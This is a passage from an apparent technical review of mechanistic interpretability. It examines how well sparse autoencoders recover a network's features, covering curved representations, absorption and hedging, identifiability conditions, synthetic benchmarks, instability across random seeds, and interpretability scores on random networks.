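| Classifier directions, one for each value | 150 |

All of these numbers are defensible. The ten latents reconstruct the curve well, and replacing only the part of the activation within the six dimensions changes where the model breaks lines. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the dictionary account a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly avoids these extra pieces, but this is easy only when researchers already know which variable to look for.

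The curve bends because the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart. On a single line, 150 well-separated positions would need vectors of very different lengths, while 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they get further apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. These similarities are interference if each count is a separate feature, but part of the curve's geometry if the count is a single feature. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that cosine similarity can encode distance along such a curve, in which case removing these similarities would destroy information.

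Even simple concepts are often represented with more dimensions than they need. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* finds that word embeddings place the months on the familiar circle, which they go around once a year, and also on a second circle, which they go around twice. A position in the night sky needs only two coordinates, but its representation in five of the seven language models examined contained blocks of three, five and seven dimensions.

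A standard probe tests whether a layer represents one chosen number, such as a release date. The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead searches for all the functions of the release date that are linearly readable. In Llama 2-7b, an older open model, it found many such functions, some easier to read than the date itself. After a rotation chosen to make them sparse, the functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The same method applied to places in the United States separated many of the states.

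The decade and state features come partly from the rotation, and other rotations describe the same curve or surface equally well. Steering the model along the time curve changed the years it gave for songs, films and books. This suggests that the model uses the curve, but doesn't establish that it uses decades.

### What sparse autoencoders do with curves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only return directions, so it has to break a curve into pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. With more latents, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. A large dictionary might therefore use its latents to divide common curves ever more finely and never represent rarer features.

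The model treats training as a choice of where to put each new latent. Suppose the i-th most common ordinary feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and a latent for that feature reduces the loss in the same proportion. Suppose also that the j-th latent on a common curve reduces the loss in proportion to 1/j^γ. If γ is smaller than α, the benefit of dividing the curve falls more slowly than that of finding new features, so most latents eventually go to the curve. With N latents, the number of features found grows only as N^(γ/α). In one simulation with a single such curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

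Whether this happens in practice depends on the geometry. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, but when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, it stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider that case more realistic, and the cone in GPT-2 has this kind of variation. Character count took up only ten of 10 million latents, which also doesn't suggest that the number of latents per feature grows without limit. The researchers leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most curves.

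Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined what SAEs learn when several curved shapes are added together. They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and varied how many latents could be active at once. When about four could be active, a small fixed group of latents spanned each shape, which they call "capture". With fewer, different latents covered separate parts of a shape ("shattering"). With more, many partly redundant latents covered a shape ("dilution").

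On Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE all tended towards dilution, using many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, while others fired for years in the same decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, shows two latents at opposite ends of the temperature curve, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat. Each label is reasonable, but someone reading the latents separately would list several features and miss the scale that connects them.

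One remedy is to group the latents again, though researchers disagree about how. Engels's team used cosine similarity and found that grouping latents by how often they fired together gave less interesting results. Bhalla and colleagues found that two measures based on firing together separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, while cosine similarity did not. They point out that latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and that latents for distant parts of a curve need not be similar.

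That comparison was small, using only three latents per concept, all chosen with the answer known. The better of their measures also works without labels. It estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents, so it can group latents that cover the same curve but never fire together. Applied to a whole dictionary, it recovered the curves for temperature and colour and found one that the team had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team describes this regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

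## Recovering a known feature set from activations

Grouping latents only helps if the latents approximate the features well. No trained network comes with a list of its features to check against, so researchers test recovery methods on synthetic activation vectors, h = Wf, built from features they already know. The method receives only a large collection of vectors h and must recover both W and f from them.

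### Reading values and finding directions

The widths given earlier for reading k active features apply when the directions W are known. Shi and colleagues treat finding W as a separate problem, and those widths don't guarantee that a method can solve it.

An encoder can return the wrong feature values even when it uses the correct directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an encoder that takes inner products with the true directions and applies a ReLU. In one of its examples, a feature with value 0.5 has its own dimension, while two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along another. The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature reads lower than the weakest, and the feature with value 0.8 reads as zero. In another example, three features with directions 120° apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and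 the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. As with the dark red and the salmon earlier, no decoder could distinguish the true values from 0.4, 0.2 and 0, because both sets of values give the same h.

An SAE can also learn feature directions well while its encoder does poorly at identifying which ones are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 4,096 random directions, then trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts. With one SAE design, the two dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.935 between matched directions. But on a given input, the latents active in both SAEs made up only 49% of those active in either. This overlap rose to 91% when they kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time, so the low overlap came mostly from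 the encoders.

### Why sparsity can single out a basis

To find directions, a method needs some way to tell a feature from a mixture of features. Take two features with perpendicular directions, so that h simply lists their values, f_1 and f_2. If the values are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, their joint density is

exp(−(f_1² + f_2²)/2) / 2π,

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round. The rotated pair s = (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and d = (f_1 − f_2)/√2 is also independent, with the same two bell curves, so no amount of data can reveal which pair the experimenter started from.

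Now suppose each feature is independently zero on 90% of inputs and takes a continuous range of values on the rest. Most of the nonzero points then lie on the f_1 axis or the f_2 axis. A mixture of the two features is zero only when both are zero, so s and d are each active on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of inputs, compared with 10% for f_1 and f_2. Searching for the sparsest description will therefore recover the original features.

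Many SAEs penalise the sum of the absolute activations instead of the number of active latents, because the sum is easier to minimise. Suppose active features have the value 1. For an input with one active feature, the penalty is 1 in the original description and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the rotated one. For an input with both features active, it is 2 in the original description and √2 in the rotated one. The original description therefore has the lower average penalty unless more than about 41% of the nonzero inputs contain both features.

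### Blue squares

Suppose every picture shows one shape, a circle or a square, in one colour, red or blue. A dictionary could have four latents for the two colours and two shapes, with each picture activating two of them. Another could have four latents for the compounds, with each picture activating only one: red circle, red square, blue circle or blue square. If blue and square have perpendicular directions and both have the value 1, the activations of the two separate latents sum to 2, while the compound latent has an activation of √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every picture perfectly, so penalising summed activation now selects the compounds, although the same penalty recovered the correct features when they were independent.

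With larger vocabularies, compounds need a bigger dictionary than separate features do. Five colours and three shapes make eight separate features but 15 compounds, so limiting or penalising dictionary size favours the separate features. In the two-by-two case, both lists have four entries, so dictionary size doesn't favour either.

Toy experiments have confirmed that SAEs learn compounds from such data. The experimenters trained a two-dimensional version of the 2022 toy model on two pairs of features, with exactly one feature from each pair in every input. In terms of the example, the model placed the two colours opposite each other on one axis and the two shapes opposite each other on the second axis. They then trained SAEs on the model's activation vectors. When colour and shape always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs learned any individual colour or shape. When the two strengths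 varied independently between 0 and 1, nearly all the SAEs learned clean compounds.

The second result is more surprising, because a picture with strong blue and a faint square isn't a multiple of "blue square". Most such pictures need two active latents whether the SAE learns compounds or separate features. But for strengths a and b, the sparsity penalty is a + b with separate features and √2 times the larger strength with compounds. These penalties average 1 and 0.94, so a 6% lower penalty is enough to change which features the SAE learns.

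The experimenters tried penalising latents that point in similar directions, but this couldn't separate the two solutions because the four compounds, like the intended features, form two opposed pairs at right angles. They also let three-quarters of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs then found the intended features, but not reliably. The intended features have a clearly lower loss on these inputs, 0.63 against 0.77, so the remaining failures probably come from training getting stuck in local minima.

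Critics replied that the SAEs had succeeded, because the plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and the SAEs had no information about which pair the experimenters had chosen. This is right for the equal-strength data, as one of the experimenters agreed, because all the points lie on two diagonal lines and nothing in the data suggests separate axes for colour and shape. The objection goes too far for the data with independent strengths, where the points fill a square evenly. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of a random point in a square are independent, but its diagonal coordinates aren't, so a method that searches for independent coordinates could find colour and shape. Searching for sparse coordinates instead favours the diagonals, which point towards the corners, because an equal mixture of two uniformly distributed coordinates has a kurtosis of 2.4 and so looks sparser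 than either coordinate alone, which has a kurtosis of 1.8.

### What the theorems require

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different solutions can have zero reconstruction error, including some in which no latent matches a feature. For example, an SAE might have three latents for two perpendicular, non-negative features. One latent points along the diagonal between the features, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other diagonal. Together they reconstruct every input exactly, though each is 45° from the nearest feature. No input activates more than two latents, so a limit of two active latents per input would not exclude this dictionary. A limit on the average number of active latents would exclude it if the features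 usually appeared alone.

Theorems that guarantee recovery therefore add conditions. The first is that any 2k feature directions must be linearly independent, so that a list of values with at most k nonzero entries can be read from h without ambiguity. If two different lists of this kind gave the same h, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and W would map it to zero, which linear independence rules out. The three arrows in a plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

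Zhou and Klindt (2026) use this condition in *Complete or Sparse* for networks trained to classify. They assume that label probabilities come from applying a softmax to weighted sums of the features. They prove that the part of h used for classification is a linear function of the features if the layer has at least as many dimensions as those sums depend on. This recovers the features only up to mixing. If the features are also k-sparse and any 2k of the true directions are linearly independent, each h has only one k-sparse explanation. The proof shows that the feature values are unique once the directions are known, but it doesn't by itself explain how to find the directions from unlabelled vectors.

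A stronger condition, restricted isometry, also protects against small errors. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every sufficiently sparse f and some small δ. In other words, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. Checking every group in a dictionary of 4,096 is hopeless, so Nelson's team require it only for groups that the data actually produce, formed by pooling the active latents of two inputs.

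The remaining conditions make it possible to find the directions. Suppose the two colours and two shapes have four perpendicular directions in four dimensions, and their strengths vary independently. The activations for blue squares then fill part of one plane, and those for blue circles fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for blue. There are four planes and four such lines, so a dictionary of four latents, with two active at a time, can reconstruct all the activations only if its latents are the colours and shapes. In the toy experiments, the network mapped all the pictures to a single plane, so there were no intersections to find.

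Nelson and colleagues turn this idea into assumptions about which latents are active together. For any two latents i and j, two random inputs must sometimes share only i as an active latent. Two random inputs must also sometimes share no active latents, with i active on one and j active on the other. The values of latents that are active together must vary freely instead of keeping a fixed ratio. Under these assumptions, restricted isometry and low reconstruction error on nearly every input guarantee that two SAEs have nearly the same directions and values, up to order and sign.

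These assumptions exclude a lot:

- Two features that always appear together, because no input can have one without the other.
- A feature that is always active, because any two inputs would then share it.
- A feature that only appears with a more general one. Two inputs that share "poodle" also share "dog", so "poodle" is never the only thing they share.

The third exclusion is probably the most damaging because language is full of hierarchical concepts, such as poodle and dog. The theorem also concerns agreement between training runs, and two runs can agree on the wrong features if, for example, the data favor compound features.

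Cui and colleagues instead let the activation probability p approach zero. They prove that the best SAE then recovers the true features, and that this solution is unique when the SAE has as many latents as there are features. In this limit, nearly every nonempty input contains only one feature, so the data lie along the feature directions and there is little to disentangle. Their proof also assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the result covers no more than two features per dimension.

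### Absorption and hedging

SAEs recover a known feature set in the easiest case. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four features activated independently, an SAE with four latents learned them perfectly.

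The team then let the second feature appear only when the first was present, without changing how often either occurred. If we call the first feature "animal" and the second "dog", the SAE's animal latent still pointed in the right direction but stayed off whenever a dog was present. The dog latent pointed along the sum of the two directions and represented both features. This is called absorption, and it happens for the same reason as in the blue square example. On the 5% of inputs with a dog, the penalty is 2 for two active latents and √2 for the combined one. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the lower penalty favors the combined latent. Someone inspecting the animal latent would find that it fires only on animals and might never notice that it doesn't fire on dogs.

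Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchies also create absorbed solutions where training can stall. At these points, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't improve the solution. Changing both together might still improve it, so the theorem doesn't show that training must end there.

When a dictionary has too few latents, a single latent can mix features that occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features, the first of which was active on 25% of inputs. When the second feature was independent of the first, the latent matched the first exactly. When the second appeared only with the first, on a fifth of the inputs where the first was active, the latent also had a component along the second feature, about a quarter as large as its component along the first.

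A short calculation explains the tilt. Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, the best single direction is the one along which the inputs have the largest average squared length. The inputs are (1, 0) with probability 0.2 and (1, 1) with probability 0.05, so this direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

0.25  0.05
0.05  0.05

Its second component is 0.24 times its first, which closely matches the trained latent. Tilting the latent toward the second feature reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. The researchers call this hedging, because the latent reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one feature well. If the second feature is less likely when the first is present, the latent gains a negative component of the second feature.

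The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. Hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse as dictionaries shrink. It also requires only that features be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy. When the SAEs had a latent for each feature, they learned merely correlated features without mixing them, so correlation alone causes mixing mainly when there are too few latents.

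### How many latents should be active?

Many SAEs have a setting for how many latents can be active, and the right value is the true number of active features. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an average of 5, 11 or 18 active latents on data with an average of 11 active features. The SAE with 11 learned the features exactly. The SAE with 5 mixed correlated features, affecting every latent. In the SAE with 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. In a smaller model with an average of two active features, setting the SAE to an average of 1.8 active latents was enough to cause mixing.

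Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many latents an SAE should have active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network with 32 features and eight dimensions, which kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. An SAE with up to four active latents recovered all 22 features. One with up to 13 recovered only 11% of them, even though its reconstruction error was 34 times smaller.

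### Larger synthetic tests

Three larger tests gave very different results for how well SAEs work. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a test with independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test with correlations, hierarchies, and features that range from very common to very rare. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied the number of features in parent–child pairs, the sparsity penalty, and the dictionary size.

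| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once, on average | Latents | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 16,000 | 85% of features matched (cosine above 0.95) |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | F1 score of 0.88 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 256 or 512 | 3.6% of features matched (cosine of at least 0.95) |

Tang's team got this result with top-k SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. A plain ReLU SAE matched no features on the same data. Its average best cosine was 0.205, only slightly above the about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. The team also tried fixing some latents to known feature directions, which they call feature anchoring. This raised the share of the other features that the top-k SAE matched from 85% to 88%, but it requires knowing some feature directions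 in advance.

In *SynthSAEBench*, the F1 score combines how often a latent is right when it fires with the share of the feature's appearances it detects. The researchers also trained linear probes with labels on the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, so the features were easy to read along a suitable direction. The SAEs did worse because they had to find the directions without labels. They also had only one latent for every four features, which makes some hedging almost unavoidable. The researchers chose this ratio because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

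Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in this test, although they were poor at reconstruction. In these SAEs, the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must progressively larger groups of latents. The SAEs with the best reconstruction used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, but they were among the worst at recovering features. Narrowing the layer, which increased interference, made these SAEs reconstruct the activation vectors better and match the features less well, because they were using the overlaps between directions to fit the data.

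That seems to conflict with Nelson's experiment, in which a similar algorithm read the values much better than the usual encoder. But Nelson's team applied the algorithm to finished dictionaries with one latent per feature, whereas in the benchmark it also shaped a dictionary that had too few latents. A flexible encoder may help if the right dictionary is available, but otherwise make the results worse.

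Plascencia reports the poorest recovery. None of 200 SAEs, spread over ten settings, recovered the full list of features. None merged a parent and child feature into one latent, although theory predicts that the best possible solution does so in a two-feature version. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Average recovery was 3.6% in the best setting, which had 512 latents, and below 0.1% in most settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but the SAEs used roughly 75 to 120 active latents to rebuild vectors containing four to eight features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure, covering all 165 settings, produced no full recovery or merging.

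Hierarchy can't be the main cause, because the SAEs did just as badly when all the features were independent. Crowding is a better explanation. With eight active features in 64 dimensions, interference is typically about 0.54 even when a feature is read along its true direction, while active features have values between 1 and 2. A threshold at 1 would let through about eight of the 248 absent features by chance, as many as are present. A ReLU encoder would therefore struggle even with the correct dictionary. The test by Tang's team has about ten active features in 768 dimensions, so interference is much smaller. Plascencia doesn't claim that recovery is impossible in the 64-dimensional setting, and a sparse-optimisation decoder might do better.

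### A matching direction that never fires

All of these comparisons use the angle between a latent and a feature, but a latent can point in the feature's direction and still be useless for detecting it. Bal tested this by removing or strengthening each matched latent and observing the toy network's output. Some matches failed this test despite cosines above 0.999. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched features failed because the latent never fired when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 failed.

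Researchers often ignore the sign of the cosine when they match latents to features, since a dictionary's signs can be arbitrary. This partly explains why a latent can match a feature without detecting it. If heads and tails point in opposite directions, a latent for heads also counts as a perfect match for tails, but a ReLU keeps it off whenever tails is present. Subtracting the heads latent would still push the network towards tails, so the latent can steer the feature even though it can't detect it. Bal found five opposed pairs that behaved this way. Respecting the sign would prevent these false matches, but it wouldn't reveal other failures in the poor SAE, which arose because the top-k rule kept selecting other latents over the matching one.

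### Assumptions built into the autoencoder

Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that each autoencoder design assumes a particular geometry for the features. A ReLU latent, for example, fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can detect a feature cleanly only if such a boundary separates the inputs that contain the feature from those that don't. In a top-k autoencoder, whether a latent fires also depends on how active the other latents are, so it has no such fixed boundary. But this design assumes that every input has about the same number of active features.

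Most SAE designs also assume that feature values are never negative. Nelson's team generated both positive and negative values, and their standard top-k SAEs agreed poorly between runs, with an average cosine of 0.61 between matched directions. When they changed only the selection rule, to keep the largest values of either sign, the cosine rose to the 0.935 reported earlier. Using an encoder that refined its estimate over several steps and a penalty for violating restricted isometry raised it to 0.999. The features were therefore recoverable, but the standard design failed to recover them because it assumed there were no negative values. In a trained network, however, researchers don't know in advance whether values of both signs are needed.

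Lubana and colleagues, also in 2025, pointed out that ordinary SAEs assume independence over time. An ordinary SAE processes one token's activation vector at a time, and its training loss is a sum over these vectors, so shuffling them would not change the loss. But some features, such as a passage being a recipe, persist for hundreds of tokens, while others, such as a word beginning with S, appear only briefly. Because the loss ignores order, the SAE can't learn to use this difference to tell them apart.

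The order of the samples can help identify the two bell-curve variables, which cannot be distinguished from their rotations when the samples are shuffled. Suppose f_1 has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, and f_2 is drawn afresh each time. Then neither variable is related to the previous value of the other. The rotated variables s and d lack this property, because s has a correlation of 0.45 with the previous value of d. Zhou and Klindt note that methods based on such correlations over time can identify individual variables that other methods recover only up to mixing.

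## Deciding what the features of a trained network are

Researchers can only test proposed features of a trained language model indirectly, for example by labeling the text that activates a latent, or by changing the latent's value and observing the model's output. A latent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because the tests support different claims.

### Six levels of evidence

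Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that one might make about a feature. For the property "this text is in French", they are roughly:

1. The layer encodes it. Some decoder predicts it from h better than anyone could without h.
2. It is readable. A decoder of a stated type recovers it with an R² of at least 1 − ε.
3. Its direction is identified. A method recovers w_i itself from a sample of activation vectors, up to order, sign and scale.
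4. The features can replace the activations. Rebuilding h from them leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
5. The model uses it. Changing the feature changes the output, through the pathway that the researchers claim.
6. The account is predictive. It correctly forecasts the results of new experiments.

A later claim can hold without all the earlier ones holding. For example, adding a vector to h might make a model write in French, which supports the fifth claim, even if the vector mixes French with a formal tone and so isn't the direction for French.

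An account can also pass level 4 and fail level 6. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, trace a model's computation by replacing parts of it with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The transcoder never does this perfectly, so they add an error term containing whatever it missed, which makes the replacement match the original model exactly on the prompt under study. The match would be just as exact if the latents were useless and the error terms supplied the whole output, but such a replacement would predict nothing about a new experiment. In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output ran through the error terms.

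### What the dictionaries found

The early dictionaries gave good reason for optimism. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model. They wanted to understand both when a latent fires and what it does to the output, and wanted the two explanations to agree, as they did for the Arabic-script latent.

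A year later, Templeton and colleagues found much more abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for sarcasm, errors in code, and deception. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. When the team raised or lowered selected latents, the model's output changed as the latents' labels suggested.

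This is level 5 evidence for those particular latents but weaker evidence for the dictionary as a whole, because the team picked successful examples and tuned the strength of each change by hand.

Later intervention experiments used stricter comparisons. Shi and colleagues describe one by Makelov and colleagues (2025), which used sentences where GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something. Makelov and colleagues replaced an activation with one from a sentence with different names, then tested whether editing only a few latents could change the answer in the same way. Trained dictionaries did this much better than dictionaries whose directions stayed at their random starting values, so the learned directions matter, at least for this task.

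In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues also describe, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction for every token in the vocabulary, based on how changes in a layer affect the model's chance of producing that token, now or later. They then split the model's activation for a concept into a combination of a few of these directions and a remainder. The combination held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept's activation, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, this happened in 5% of trials.

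The experiment shows that variance can be a very misleading measure of importance, but it doesn't show that the model has one feature per token. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on output tokens and then measured output tokens, which favored directions of this kind. The remainder may well matter for something else. The models in the report were also private, and there is no known replication.

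### Splitting as dictionaries grow

Latents keep dividing as dictionaries get larger, which researchers call feature splitting. If a model has one true set of features, the latents should stop changing once the dictionary is large enough to find that set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an early example from the one-layer model in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

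Splitting can occur because the small dictionary blurred together features that the larger one could resolve, but an SAE can also split latents when there are no finer features to find. Makelov's team drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

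They also found a less tidy case in GPT-2 Small, where a simple binary property, the order in which two names appear, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. It's hard to see these latents as ten finer features. To know whether they are, one would need to test whether they play different roles in the model, which nobody seems to have done.

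### Neither complete nor atomic

To make the question precise, Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

One test of completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Reconstruction should improve if a latent adds new information, and get worse if it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already has, because that information is then added twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 mostly improved reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below this threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar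 latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling of the number of latents still lowered it by 6%. This suggests that the small dictionaries were missing things, and the larger ones probably were too.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from a few of its 2,304 "meta-latents". With about four meta-latents active per direction, it explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland, and words starting with R, among others. Given only the descriptions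 of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

These decompositions are weaker evidence against atomic features than they seem, because directions can share parts even when the features are not compounds. In the bag-of-words network of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions because the network used one word to help reconstruct another. An SAE trained on those directions would presumably find components for sport or science, even though every feature on the list was a single word. The test also left 45% of the variance unexplained, and it covered only directions, not which latents fire together or what happens when someone edits the meta-latents.

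The training objective is stronger evidence for compounds, because it is known to reward a single "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries did resemble several latents in a smaller one, as combinations would. Leask's team concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and their experiments did not include dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

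### Different seeds, different latents

Dictionary size affects the result, which is perhaps unsurprising because it is a choice. The random seed used to start training ought to matter less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs differed only in their random seed; each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

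They paired the latents to maximize total similarity, once using the directions that write to h and once using the directions that read from it. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents qualified. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unmatched latents had worse descriptions on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary fired on short strings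 of characters inside longer words.

Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, but rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation agreed more than top-k SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries have reproduced the same features.

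In a much larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

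| Study | Model | Latents | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 94% of latents have a close match |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | the average latent reappears in about 75% of runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% of latents shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% of latents shared |

The effect of size looks larger in the table than it is, because the models, layers and matching rules also differ. But Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they varied only size.

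The unstable latents, those that failed to reappear, were also less important. Gerasimov's team removed stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

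The individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was much the same. The team thinks each SAE finds the same region of activation space but picks its own axes within it. They reproduced this in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered the subspace containing the true features but not the features themselves. SAEs trained with different seeds could therefore disagree even if the network has a definite list of features, because the method can't resolve them.

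Gerasimov's team also improved agreement between runs by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and training briefly from there. The resulting dictionary consisted mostly of stable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This is a practical gain, but the method selects latents that recur across runs, and every run has the same training objective. If that objective rewards a latent for "blue square", the latent will also recur reliably.

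Some reported agreement between dictionaries comes from how they were initialized. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung, which examined a design that had seemed unusually stable. Its dictionaries all started from the same directions, so they agreed perfectly before any training. When the dictionaries were initialized independently, the design had no advantage in stability.

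### Scores that random networks can match

Readable descriptions are the main reason people believe in particular latents. To test how strong this evidence is, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the results. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and had to use it to recognise text that activated the latent.

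In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights were nearly the same, but in the smallest, the trained version did noticeably better. Scores dropped almost to chance when every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, which shows that the scoring itself was working.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same token consistently. A latent that fires on "Monday" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about Mondays. The latents of random models mostly fired on one token or a few at every depth. In trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model had built up more abstract features, but the usual average score did not reflect this difference.

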